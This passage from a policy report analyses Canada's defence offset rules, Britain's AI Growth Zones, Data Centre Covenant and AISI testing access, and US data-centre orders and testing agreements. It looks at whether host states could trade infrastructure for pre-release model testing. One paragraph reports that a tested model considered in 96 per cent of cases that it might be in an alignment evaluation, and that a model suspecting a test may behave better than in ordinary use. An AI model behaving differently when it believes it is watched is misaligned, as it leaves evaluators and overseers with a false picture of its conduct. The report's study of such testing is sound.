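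The template also limits some of the mechanisms that inflated South Africa's credits. Multipliers run from four to nine, and credit from multiplied investments in small companies cannot exceed a quarter of the obligation. A company can use banked credit for up to half of a new obligation but cannot trade it with other companies. It can replace one activity with another only if it shows exceptional circumstances. The new activity must be at least as technically sophisticated as the old one, and it must be one that would not have lowered the company's score in the original competition. Such a rule would have made it harder for South Africa's submarine supplier to win with an ambitious plan and deliver a smaller one.

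### What a shortfall costs

The template sets liquidated damages at 10 per cent of a general shortfall and 20 per cent of a shortfall in the commitments that earned points in the bid, though officials can change both rates for each project. All remedies together cannot exceed 10 per cent of the contract price. For an invented contract worth C$500 million, the damages would be:

| What the company fails to deliver | Damages |
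|---|---|
| C$40m of general business | C$4m |
| C$40m of scored commitments, replaced with other business | C$8m |
| Everything | C$50m (the cap) |

A seller that delivered nothing would therefore lose 10 per cent of the contract price. In the earlier Indian example, a seller that missed every target for five years would pay penalties of about 3.4 per cent of the price if the offset was 30 per cent.

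The damages a company owes Canada for breaking its promises are still much smaller than the value of those promises. As in India, a company facing penalties of this size may well buy slightly more expensive local parts, but it has little reason to give away valuable technology.

The government can act before the contract ends. If a company falls behind schedule, officials can hold back part of the payments for the equipment unless the company submits an acceptable plan for catching up. Officials can also end the contract over certain major failures.

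### The official figures

The department's *ITB annual report 2025* (2025) contains the latest results and covers 117 contracts active in 2024. The table compares these results with the department's 2021 figures, as Penney and Kho report them.

| C$ billion | 2021 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Total obligations | 43.0 | 83.8 |
| Completed | 27.4 | 40.1 |
| In progress | 7.3 | 20.3 |
| Not yet identified | 8.3 | 23.4 |
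| Share completed | 64% | 48% |

The completed share fell because Canada signed many new contracts, not because companies stopped delivering. Between 2023 and 2024, 19 new obligations added C$16.9 billion, and changes to existing contracts added C$6.4 billion. Companies have an average of 16 years to meet an obligation, and for contracts more than five years old, only 12 per cent of the required business has yet to be identified.

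Those long deadlines also make the absence of defaults less impressive. Damages normally fall due at the end of a contract, and only five obligations closed between 2023 and 2024. The department's annual report mentions no penalties. Industry Canada's evaluation for 2008 to 2013 reported that Canada had not sought damages from any company, but it relied on the officials who ran the programme for this. Some companies fell behind, and officials rejected some activities, such as transfers of fairly old technology. The companies then had to propose something else, and officials offered to help them find partners.

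The lack of penalties could mean that the threat of damages worked, or that companies had enough time and choice to find business that counted toward their obligations. Both are probably partly true, and no study has separated their effects.

### Which business earned the credit

Penney and Kho examined C$18.3 billion of business that companies completed between 2015 and 2019. Multipliers, which did so much damage in South Africa, had little effect in Canada. They applied to about C$142 million of spending, which was 0.8 per cent of the total before multiplication and 4.9 per cent of the credit after it. Companies used them most often for investment in universities and colleges.

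About 53 per cent of the business was work on the equipment or services that Canada was buying. A company that wins a contract to maintain Canadian aircraft in Canada can therefore meet much of its obligation by doing that work. The government may want this, but it makes compliance much easier than setting up an unrelated research laboratory would be.

Much of the money also stayed within the sellers' own corporate groups. In the 2014 evaluation, companies that were themselves prime contractors received 63 per cent of the value claimed, though the evaluators matched companies by name and may have missed some affiliates. The policy was meant partly to build up small Canadian suppliers, but Penney and Kho found that small and medium-sized companies received only 12 per cent of the business in the period they studied. Of the roughly C$16 billion that went to large companies, Canadian-owned ones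 received about 31 per cent and American-owned ones 52 per cent. Foreign-owned factories still employ Canadians, and Penney and Kho expected this result because Canada's defence industry is closely tied to that of the United States.

### How much was additional

Some suppliers benefited substantially. The 2014 evaluation describes a simulation company with 20 employees and no defence business that grew more than tenfold in five years after an obligation connected it with a large contractor. In a later survey for the department's *Industrial and Technological Benefits Policy Evaluation Report* (2020), 46 per cent of companies that had received work said they had become qualified suppliers as a result, though only 45 of the 194 companies contacted completed the survey.

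The evidence for the policy as a whole is much weaker. The 2014 evaluation treated most of the work as additional because large contractors said in interviews that they would otherwise have placed it abroad. The contractors had an interest in saying so, since their credit depended on the same claim. Only 28 per cent of the suppliers surveyed had never had a contract with the seller before.

The department now says that the policy supports more than 40,400 jobs a year. It estimates this by entering the value of the credited business into a model of how spending moves through the economy. Of these jobs, 18,700 are at companies that receive the work, 12,500 are at their suppliers, and 9,200 come from what all those employees spend. The 2020 evaluation used the same kind of model, and its main assumption was that without this work the companies would have "failed to find any other markets". The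 evaluation says that some would have found other work, so the jobs "may not all be incremental". The model can estimate how many jobs a given amount of spending supports, but not whether that spending would have happened without the policy.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found the same problem in the department's targets. One target was for defence industry revenue to grow by 40 per cent between 2014 and 2024. The industry met it, but the department could not say how much of the growth was due to the policy, and inflation and foreign wars had also raised revenue. Other targets required no improvement. For example, small and medium-sized companies already accounted for 15.1 per cent of obligations when the department set a target of at least 15 per cent. Total employment in the industry rose over the audit period, but the number of highly skilled jobs fell.

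The auditor also questioned the records behind the compliance figures. Most of the contracts it sampled had inaccurate values in the department's database, and one entry understated an obligation by C$33 million, or almost half. Officials had a tool for deciding how thoroughly to check each company's claims, but they rarely followed its recommendations, and when they departed from them they always chose a less rigorous method. Of 60 purchases above C$100 million, the policy did not apply to eight, and two carried obligations below the full contract value. These gaps do not lower the compliance rate, which covers only obligations the government imposed.

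This means the government checked the official totals less thoroughly than the contract template would allow, but it doesn't show that companies invented their claims.

### What Canada may have paid

The policy costs the department little to run. According to the 2020 evaluation, the department spent C$36.3 million on it over five years, or 0.6 per cent of the value of the contracts signed under the new policy in that time. This figure excludes anything companies add to their prices.

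The auditor found six purchases in which the policy had affected cost, timing or competition. Three of them cost more, and two of those three also suffered delays in negotiation. One of these delays had already set back the delivery of important military equipment by a year. In the other three, potential bidders did not bid, at least partly because they thought the industrial requirements were too risky or impossible to meet.

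One C$9 million contract included a 4 per cent management fee for handling the industrial obligations. The auditor reasoned that such fees could reach hundreds of millions of dollars on the three more expensive purchases, which were together worth several billion dollars. That is possible, but the 4 per cent figure comes from a single contract, and fees may not rise in proportion to the price.

Better figures may be hard to get. When the Parliamentary Budget Officer asked for analysis of the policy's effect on prices, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2025) replied that little was available. Contractors usually treat these costs as commercially sensitive, and officials find them hard to separate from other influences on price. The department was still considering how to carry out the cost study the auditor had recommended.

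Mondaq's *Industrial and Technological Benefits Policy* reports that Canada's February 2026 defence industrial strategy confirmed the policy as a main tool and signalled a move away from its focus on compliance.

### Why sellers' reports and audits disagree

The United States collects offset data from sellers. Federal regulations (eCFR) require American companies to report offset agreements worth more than $5 million. Figures for 2025 were due by 15 June 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements Related to Sales* (2026). The bureau combines the figures and reports to Congress each year on how offsets affect American industry.

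These reports show what sellers do across many countries. Technology transfer, for example, accounted for most of the multiplied transactions that American companies reported for 2011, while in Canada the multipliers went mainly to universities and colleges. But Congress wants to know whether offsets harm American suppliers, which is a different question from whether the buying country benefits. The published totals also combine many companies' figures, so a buyer cannot use them to check a particular promise.

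A seller can truthfully report complete success on a deal that an auditor in the buying country would criticise, because the seller reports only the credit it has earned. The auditor also asks how much of the business was new and what the buyer paid for it.

Sellers and governments can also disagree about whether the work counts. By the end of 2018, India's sellers had claimed 59 per cent of what was due, but the ministry had accepted only 28 per cent. A government's own figures can also make its performance look better than it was. Canada's department met its target of checking most annual reports within 180 days, but it started counting only when it acknowledged a report, and acknowledging one took 42 days on average instead of the intended 10.

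### What model testing could share

Canada gets companies to make commitments while they still want something from it. A host state could do the same by scoring testing commitments when several companies compete for a site or a grid connection. It could also copy Canada's rule that a winner may replace a commitment only if the replacement would not have lowered its score. A developer that won by offering its flagship model for testing could not then substitute a small one. The AI developer would have to join the bid along with the data centre operator.

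Repeat business probably helps compliance in Canada too. The 40 sellers held 72 contracts in 2014, and the template lets the government publish each company's compliance record. A developer that expects to need more power in the same country would have a similar reason to keep its promises, but one that can expand elsewhere would have less reason to do so.

Canada can calculate contractual damages from a shortfall in dollars and deduct them from payments it still owes. A testing agreement could easily include damages too, but a missed test has no obvious dollar value, and a government that supplies a site and a grid connection may not owe the developer any money from which to deduct them.

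The unit of measurement is the hardest part of Canada's policy to copy. For the purpose of the contract, a dollar spent at one Canadian factory can replace a dollar spent at another, but three tests of minor models cannot replace one test of the most capable. Model access is easier to verify than spending, because the government's own testers receive it and know when the model arrived and what they could do with it. Canadian officials have to reconstruct a company's purchases from its invoices.

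## The United Kingdom: growth zones, the Data Centre Covenant and AISI's access

Britain's AISI already has the expertise to test unreleased models, and the government offers a growing set of incentives for data centres. So far it has not tied the incentives to testing. Developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily, while the incentives go to companies that build data centres, on conditions that have little to do with model safety.

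### What a growth zone offers

An AI Growth Zone is an area the government has chosen for very large AI data centres. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), counts five zones, each able to support more than 500 megawatts. Britain's data centres have a total capacity of about 2 gigawatts, so one zone at full capacity would add at least a quarter.

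Most of the terms appear in *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department considers grid connections the biggest obstacle, because far more projects are queuing than the network can serve and some are speculative. It plans to remove speculative projects from the queue and give the zones priority for the capacity this frees. It will also reserve future capacity for the zones at particular points on the network. It is exploring whether builders could put up their own high-voltage lines and substations instead of waiting for the network company.

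The zones also get help with planning. A national team of specialists, with a budget of £4.5 million, advises councils that have never handled such an application. Ministers can protect land in a zone from other uses, and in England they can take a planning application away from the council and decide it themselves. The department wanted to see whether it could cut decision times for the largest projects from 18 months to 12. According to Clark and colleagues, the government has since told English councils to give substantial weight to the national need for data centres.

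From April 2027, data centres in some growth zones will pay less for electricity. The discount for a 500-megawatt site is up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. Wind farms in these areas sometimes generate more power than the grid can carry, so a large new customer nearby lowers the cost of running the whole system. The National Wealth Fund and UK Export Finance, both public finance bodies, may also help fund projects.

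The department set no condition about AI models or safety testing, and it asked for little else. Even the local benefits come mostly from public money. The government will spend up to £5 million in each zone on skills and the use of AI. English councils will keep all the growth in business rates in the zones for 25 years, which could bring them £5 million to £10 million a year from each site.

### What the offer is worth

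DSIT estimates that a 500-megawatt data centre could save up to £80 million a year on electricity. At a saving of £24 per megawatt-hour, the site would have to use about 3.3 million megawatt-hours, equivalent to running at 76 per cent of full load all year. At the same rate, a 100-megawatt site would save £16 million a year, or roughly $20 million. That is about three days' revenue for the Carnegie Endowment's modelled facility of that size, which earns nearly $200 million a month when new.

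The discount also has to offset Britain's much higher power costs. Clark and colleagues cite the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, which found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. In the Carnegie calculation, doubling the electricity price cut the life-cycle value of an American facility by $441 million. If the loss grows in proportion, quadrupling the price would cut it by about $1.3 billion. The full Scottish discount is worth £192 million over twelve years. The comparison is rough because the two studies may assume different British prices, but the discount would still leave most of the gap.

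The department also expects its measures to reduce time to power by up to five years. The British average is 34 months, according to the Carnegie research, so only a project facing an unusually long wait could save that much. A company that could build in Texas in two years would be unlikely to accept such a wait.

An electricity discount has one advantage over a grid connection for a government that wants to attach conditions. The company receives the discount every year, so the government could suspend it if the company stopped cooperating.

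### The Data Centre Covenant

On 28 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced a Data Centre Covenant in the Budget. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets out five tests. The government encourages every data centre to meet them, and "strategic" ones must do so to qualify for extra help. The government makes the exchange explicit, promising faster and more certain delivery "in return for responsible development" (quoted in Woollacott, *Data Centre Covenant*, 2026).

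The help comes from a new Ministerial Control Centre, which the Minister for AI chairs, with support from Treasury and energy ministers. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), it can do four things for a site of sufficient strategic value:

- reserve a grid connection for it, or give it capacity that other projects have released
- work with the National Energy System Operator (NESO) and the network companies to find places where power may be available before 2030
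- help it take over another data centre's contract for a connection before 2030
- let it generate its own power on site until the grid connection is ready

The government will allow on-site generation only for "exceptionally strategic" projects, and only when the other three measures can't supply power in time. This may be the most valuable of the four measures. In the Carnegie study, starting on gas generators saved American projects one year, and a similar saving in Britain would be worth about $550 million to a 100-megawatt facility. On-site generation is a good incentive to bargain with because it is scarce and valuable, and ministers can choose case by case who gets it.

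### The five tests

Like defence offsets, several of the tests call for side benefits such as local spending and purchases from British suppliers. The table combines the Treasury's wording with Bot Mutiny's summary.

| Test | What a data centre should do | Fixed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Cover the energy costs it creates and make credible commitments for the grid capacity it requests | None |
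| Local communities | Agree a Local Benefit Plan with "substantial" investment, linked to the size of the site | None |
| Environment | Use energy and water efficiently, reuse waste heat where there is a local user, and report each year | Power Usage Effectiveness of 1.3 or better |
| Jobs and supply chains | Create local jobs and apprenticeships, prefer British suppliers and support British AI hardware | None |
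| Security | Provide secure computing for public services, work with national security bodies, share information and join exercises | None |

Power Usage Effectiveness is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computers use. At 1.3, a site whose computers draw 100 megawatts draws another 30, mainly for cooling. This is the only one of the tests that anyone could check against a number. It is also easy for the largest companies to meet, so it changes little about what they would do anyway. Google already reports an average of about 1.1 across its own data centres.

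Without a fixed minimum, the result of the jobs test can depend on who is judging. Clark and colleagues mention a £10 billion campus planned in Blyth, Northumberland, which its backers expect to create 400 permanent jobs on site, or one for every £25 million. That could count as a success or a failure. Canada would also have asked whether purchases from a British supplier were new, but the Treasury's wording on suppliers contains no such check.

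Bot Mutiny found no penalty for missing a test. The government can refuse to help a site that does not meet the tests, which is a real sanction for a company stuck in the queue for a grid connection. But a company can't show whether it has created jobs, supplied heat to a hospital or given public services reliable computing until the site is running, and by then it has its connection. Mount Pleasant had the same difficulty when it built roads and water mains for Foxconn's factory.

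### The security test does not ask for models

Bot Mutiny lists no condition on model testing under the security test, which is the natural place for one. Under this test, data centres should give the National Health Service (NHS) and other public services secure and reliable access to computing power. They should work with national technical authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and share relevant information with the government. They should also take part in government exercises on which essential services to prioritise, presumably in case computing power runs short.

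An official would find it hard to stretch "relevant information" to cover safety test results when dealing with a company that rents out chips, because the company knows little about what its customers' models can do. It does hold information such as records of outages, spare capacity and attempted break-ins, but this is useful for a different purpose.

Work with the National Cyber Security Centre could still make AI safer. If a developer runs its most capable model in a British data centre, the servers there hold a copy of the model, and better security makes that copy harder to steal. The data centre's operator can commit to this work without the developer's agreement, but it gives AISI no new right to examine the model.

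The Treasury plainly had AISI in mind, because the Covenant's introduction counts the institute among Britain's strengths. But the access the Covenant discusses is for using models, not testing them. It estimates that Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, partly to have "secure access to AI models locally". Healey made the same case in Parliament. *UK Budget 2026* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the Chancellor based the plans on "sovereignty and security" and wanted to keep sensitive data from public services and the armed forces in Britain. There is no sign that ministers asked for model testing and were refused, so we can't tell from the Covenant whether data centre companies would have accepted such a condition.

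The government could still ask for testing later, because it has promised to define "strategic" and to set additional criteria for strategic sites. Each month of delay does some harm, however. Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* reports that lawyers already think uncertainty about the conditions could complicate decisions on whether to build. A company that has planned a site around five known tests will not welcome a sixth that depends on its tenants.

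### Objections to the Covenant

Public criticism of the Covenant has mostly been about energy and the environment. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates local campaigns against data centres, called it "completely lacking in teeth" in an interview (Alexander, 2026, *Completely lacking in teeth*). She argued that other countries were restraining data centres while Britain was "rolling out the red carpet". Denmark, for example, is moving them to the back of its grid connection queue.

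Irish politicians warned Alexander about the strain that data centres can put on the electricity supply. Data centres used about 15 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2021 and 23 per cent in 2025. Paul Murphy, a member of the Irish parliament's AI committee, said data centres had absorbed all the renewable capacity that Ireland had added since 2017. When the grid around Dublin reached capacity, the authorities temporarily stopped new connections there, and companies turned to sites with their own gas turbines. Developers of several large British projects are also considering turbines.

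A British government spokesperson replied that data centres were a vital part of the economy and that the government expected them to run on clean power, with exceptions "only in extremely limited circumstances". If ministers stick to that, it answers the worry about turbines, but not the complaint that the Covenant lacks enforcement, since Clark and colleagues also describe the Covenant as voluntary.

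Restrictions in Denmark and Ireland leave companies with fewer places to build data centres in northern Europe, which should increase Britain's bargaining power. But local environmental opposition gives ministers a more urgent use for it than safety testing. A minister who can ask for only one more concession will probably choose lower bills or a new park over three weeks' access to an unreleased model, because voters will notice those benefits.

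### Sites without tenants

Britain's bargaining power also depends on how much companies want to build there. The day after the Budget, the group Science Works published an analysis of planned British data centres. Only 13 per cent of the planned capacity was under construction and more than two-fifths had no announced tenants, according to City AM's *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (2026). Will Stone, who contributed to the analysis, said that "demand for UK compute might be low too".

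However, Microsoft had planned a large AI data centre in Essex with the British company Nscale, but pulled out after delays in getting power threatened the timetable. Here a large tenant did want British capacity, and a faster connection might have kept it. Power delays could also explain the empty sites, because few developers will commit to a building that may not have electricity for years.

A testing agreement is hard to attach to a site without a tenant, because there may be no AI developer for the government to bargain with when the Control Centre reserves power for the site. An operator still looking for its first customer would also be the least able to promise to rent only to developers that had agreed to testing. The condition would be easier to attach to a project with a named developer. Ministers could make having a named developer one of the criteria for calling a project "strategic",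 although this would favour the few companies big enough to commit early.

### The memorandum with OpenAI

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is the closest Britain has come to putting data centres and safety testing into one agreement. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intent that usually creates no legal duty.

Its third section concerns infrastructure. OpenAI will work with the department to "identify potential routes" to deliver the government's priorities, which "may include exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones". Both "may" and "exploring" weaken the commitment, so OpenAI could comply by discussing the zones and then deciding not to take part.

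Under the fourth section, on technical information, the two sides will collaborate to understand what models can do and what security risks they pose. This "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI, with a new programme for sharing technical information, and exploring joint safety research. The section does not mention unreleased models, how long testers would have them or whether the safeguards would be off. Its reference to an existing partnership means that AISI had a relationship with OpenAI before any talk of growth zones.

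No clause makes one section depend on the other, so OpenAI could build in a growth zone without giving AISI anything new, or expand its work with AISI without ever building. The infrastructure section lists evaluating models, along with training and deploying them, among the British capabilities that the two sides might strengthen. That concerns Britain's general ability to evaluate models and gives AISI no right to any particular one, though a generous reader could see the beginnings of a trade in it.

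The memorandum ends by stating that it is voluntary and not legally binding. The government gave no specific site or connection, and OpenAI promised to collaborate. The memorandum set no deadline or penalty, and nobody was assigned to measure the result.

OpenAI followed up on infrastructure in September 2025, when it announced Stargate UK with Nscale and the chipmaker Nvidia. It said it would explore taking up to 8,000 Nvidia processors in early 2026, possibly rising to 31,000. One of the planned sites was in the North East growth zone. In April 2026 OpenAI put the project on hold, citing energy costs and regulation. The government had no contract to enforce, but the pause also gave OpenAI no excuse to stop working with AISI, because the memorandum had never linked that work to infrastructure. Under a formal trade of infrastructure support for testing access, a developer that abandoned its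 data centre could also withdraw the access.

Britain signed memoranda with two other developers, Anthropic in February 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. Both cover work with AISI and plans to use AI in science or public services. Google DeepMind was more specific than OpenAI about some of what it would provide, including an automated materials laboratory and priority access for British scientists to some of its research tools. These are useful, but they again give Britain access to use the technology.

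### How AISI obtained its access

AISI's access began as a political promise that leading developers made in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit. They agreed that governments could test their models, but did not settle what counted as a test, when it would happen or what would follow if a developer refused.

Disputes arose within months. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that developers wanted to know what the tests involved, how long they would take and what would happen if AISI found a problem. In April, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only large developer to have given AISI anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

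AISI has obtained pre-deployment access to models. In June 2024 Anthropic said that it had given AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. AISI and its American counterpart then published joint tests of an upgraded version of that model in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. By 2026 AISI typically tested leading models before release, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

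AISI's 2024 tests all came before the government announced its growth zones in January 2025, so AISI can't have obtained that access in return for land or power. Developers had other reasons to cooperate. They had made a public promise, and AISI's specialists could find weaknesses in their models for free. A well-funded institute is also attractive to work with, and *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Britain may have gained more access by funding testers than it would have by discounting electricity.

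The weakness of the arrangement was that developers could withdraw whenever they liked. In September 2026, pressure to do so came from Washington. Until then, it had been easy to imagine a developer withdrawing for commercial reasons, such as to launch ahead of a rival.

### September and October 2026

Early that autumn Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

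On 22 September Anthropic launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. That day President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

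A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The official said the government wanted to be sure that its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The first reason is somewhat persuasive, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws endangers any system its users target, and each additional group with access adds some risk of a leak. That reason justifies a delay better than a refusal, and the White House said it wanted a delay. The official also described this as the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy was either recent or loosely applied, because AISI had been receiving American models before release for two years.

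In practice, a delay can remove all the benefit of early access, because after launch AISI can use a model only as any other customer does. Only American organisations had Mythos 5.1, so AISI and other British organisations could neither test it nor use it as customers.

How far each company complied is less certain. Stan, relying on Politico, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. According to Kelly, the September launches were the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. There is less evidence about OpenAI. Politico reported that OpenAI had received the request, and the company declined to comment to Bloomberg.

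The White House then seems to have changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The next day, the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of that report. Neither the president's representatives nor the two companies had yet commented, so the Telegraph was the only source for the reversal at that point.

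Later events support it. AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November, and published some of the results in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A host state would want early access to produce findings like this, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The testing also shows that at least one of the two companies had resumed giving AISI unreleased models within weeks.

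### Whether a data centre deal would have helped

The interruption was brief. Politico's report and the Telegraph's report of the reversal were seventeen days apart, though AISI had lost access to Mythos 5.1 before the first of them. Nobody has explained publicly why the White House changed its mind, and there is no evidence that British grid connections played a part. The Treasury published the Covenant seventeen days after the reported reversal. This was a good opportunity to ask for firmer access, but the Treasury asked for computing power for hospitals instead.

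A binding agreement might have made some difference, because the White House made a request in September 2026 rather than issuing an order. When Washington refused to let Lockheed Martin transfer fighter technology to South Korea, it applied export law, which left Lockheed no choice. A developer with no obligation to Britain had good reason to comply with the White House's request, particularly Anthropic, which the Commerce Department had forced to cut off foreign users only three months earlier. A developer that owed AISI a test, and would lose something valuable by missing it, could have told the White House that it needed a formal order. Governments often ask for things that they would hesitate to order, since an order needs a legal basis and may be challenged in court.

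That argument has limits. The same administration had shown in June that it was willing to issue an order, so asking for one might have led it to issue one. American developers also depend on their own government for much more than they could get from Britain, including permission to sell their newest models abroad. A company that had to offend one of the two governments would probably offend the British one, even if that meant losing an electricity discount worth three days' revenue.

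A penalty would also have been slow. If AISI had missed a test on 22 September, officials would have had to establish the breach, hear the company's explanation and decide what to withhold, and the dispute might have ended before they finished. Cutting power to a data centre would have been quicker, but it would have hurt the operator and every other tenant because of a decision made in Washington.

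Large investments could help Britain in a less formal way. A developer with billions of pounds committed to British sites would have reason to argue Britain's case in Washington, and American officials might listen to an American company more readily than to a foreign ministry. In September 2026, Stargate UK was on hold and Microsoft was out of the Essex project, so Britain had less of this influence than it had expected a year earlier.

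## The United States: federal sites, testing agreements and export controls

In January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered companies federal land for AI data centres on condition that they cooperate with government evaluations of the models there. President Trump revoked the order in July, before anyone had built anything under it. The government still obtained access to unreleased models through agreements with developers.

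### What leaseholders would have owed

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each for "frontier" data centres, defined as those that could develop a model about as good as the best of its time. Companies would compete for the sites, and the winners could apply for leases.

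Leaseholders would pay market value for the land and cover all the costs, including the government's environmental reviews. In return, they would be able to build sooner, because agencies would try to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025 and the Energy Department would look for spare grid capacity nearby.

In return, the two departments were to write ten kinds of terms into the leases. Four of them concerned security or the models themselves.

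| Subject | What the lease had to require |
|---|---|
| Security | Follow government-approved standards for protecting the site and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| Testing | Sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department on research and evaluations of models at the site |
| Investors | Report who was funding the project, and limit the role of anyone officials rejected on security grounds |
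| Government use | Join regular assessments of what the models meant for national security, and offer the models to the government at market rates or better |

The testing term covered any model that a company developed, ran or stored at the site, so it included tenants' models. But only the data centre's owner or operator had to sign, and the order allowed these to be different companies. An owner that rented its chips to a developer could have signed a memorandum about models it did not control.

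The memorandum only had to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". The order did not say whether testers would receive models before release, how long they would have them or whether the models' safeguards would be off. Refusing to sign would have broken the lease, but a leaseholder that signed and then delivered very little would have been hard to penalise. The order's provisions on federal sites mention penalties only once, for breaches of future rules on protecting computer hardware.

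Officials could also leave out any term they judged inconsistent with their legal powers or the public interest. The order listed sixteen criteria for choosing among bidders, but none gave credit for a better offer on model testing, so a bidder had no reason to offer more than the minimum. Canada, by contrast, scores side promises while companies are still competing for a contract.

### Cancelled before construction

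Trump's replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), still offers federal land. It adds the prospect of loans, grants and tax incentives for projects that commit at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts. It doesn't require companies to let anyone evaluate their models, so they could now get more government support with fewer obligations.

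In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House justified the revocation by citing the old order's "DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). If that was the real reason, the testing term disappeared because of the other terms in Biden's order. For example, leaseholders would have had to match their electricity use with new clean power hour by hour, and the departments would have favoured bidders with high labour standards.

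The new order leaves most conditions to the agencies that manage the land. It makes leases on military bases subject to "security and force protection considerations", which concern the safety of the base. The law firm Perkins Coie lists four Energy Department competitions for sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, South Carolina and Kentucky, that opened in September or October 2025. The department could put a testing term in those leases, but it is no longer required to.

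The clean power condition no longer seems to apply. Biden's order counted gas power as clean only if the plant captured at least 90 per cent of its carbon dioxide. In July 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) announced a project in western Kentucky, which ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes as a data centre and gas complex.

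On 20 July 2026, the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina (NNSA, 2026). This was more than six months after Biden's target date for starting construction. Amentum is not a frontier developer, so even a strict testing term in its lease would depend on its tenants.

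The companies lost nothing from the cancellation because they had not yet received any land under the old terms. A signed lease would have protected the government better because it binds both parties, while an executive order only instructs officials. But a new administration could still have chosen not to request any models, much as South Korea waived Lockheed Martin's penalty for the late satellite.

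The timetable weakened the promise further, because testers could not examine models at a site until it had some, and Biden's order aimed for data centres to reach full capacity by the end of 2027. In early 2025 the government was offering land in return for tests that might not start for nearly three years. A host state with an election due before its data centre opens faces the same risk, unless the developer's duty to allow testing begins when the deal is signed and covers models it trains elsewhere.

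### Testing agreements without land

The office that was supposed to sign the memoranda already had access to models. The office, then called the US AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the office announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, five months before Biden offered land.

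These agreements survived the change of government, although CAISI renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Within days of returning to office in January 2025, Trump repealed a Biden order that had required AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai (高, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the government after the repeal, which suggests that they found the arrangement useful, or at least not very burdensome.

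On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with three more developers, which NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* names as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says the agreements allow tests before and after release. Developers "may" also supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, which leaves the decision to them.

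Developers have commercial reasons to agree. RUSI notes that a close relationship with the US government can help a company win public contracts and stay ahead of competitors.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed another executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a voluntary system for testing such models before release. It works like this:

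1. Agencies build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
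4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over a model for a single day would still meet the terms. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, not to the public, although CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and others have described it as a preview before public release. If partners get the model a few weeks before the public, the government sees it that much earlier.

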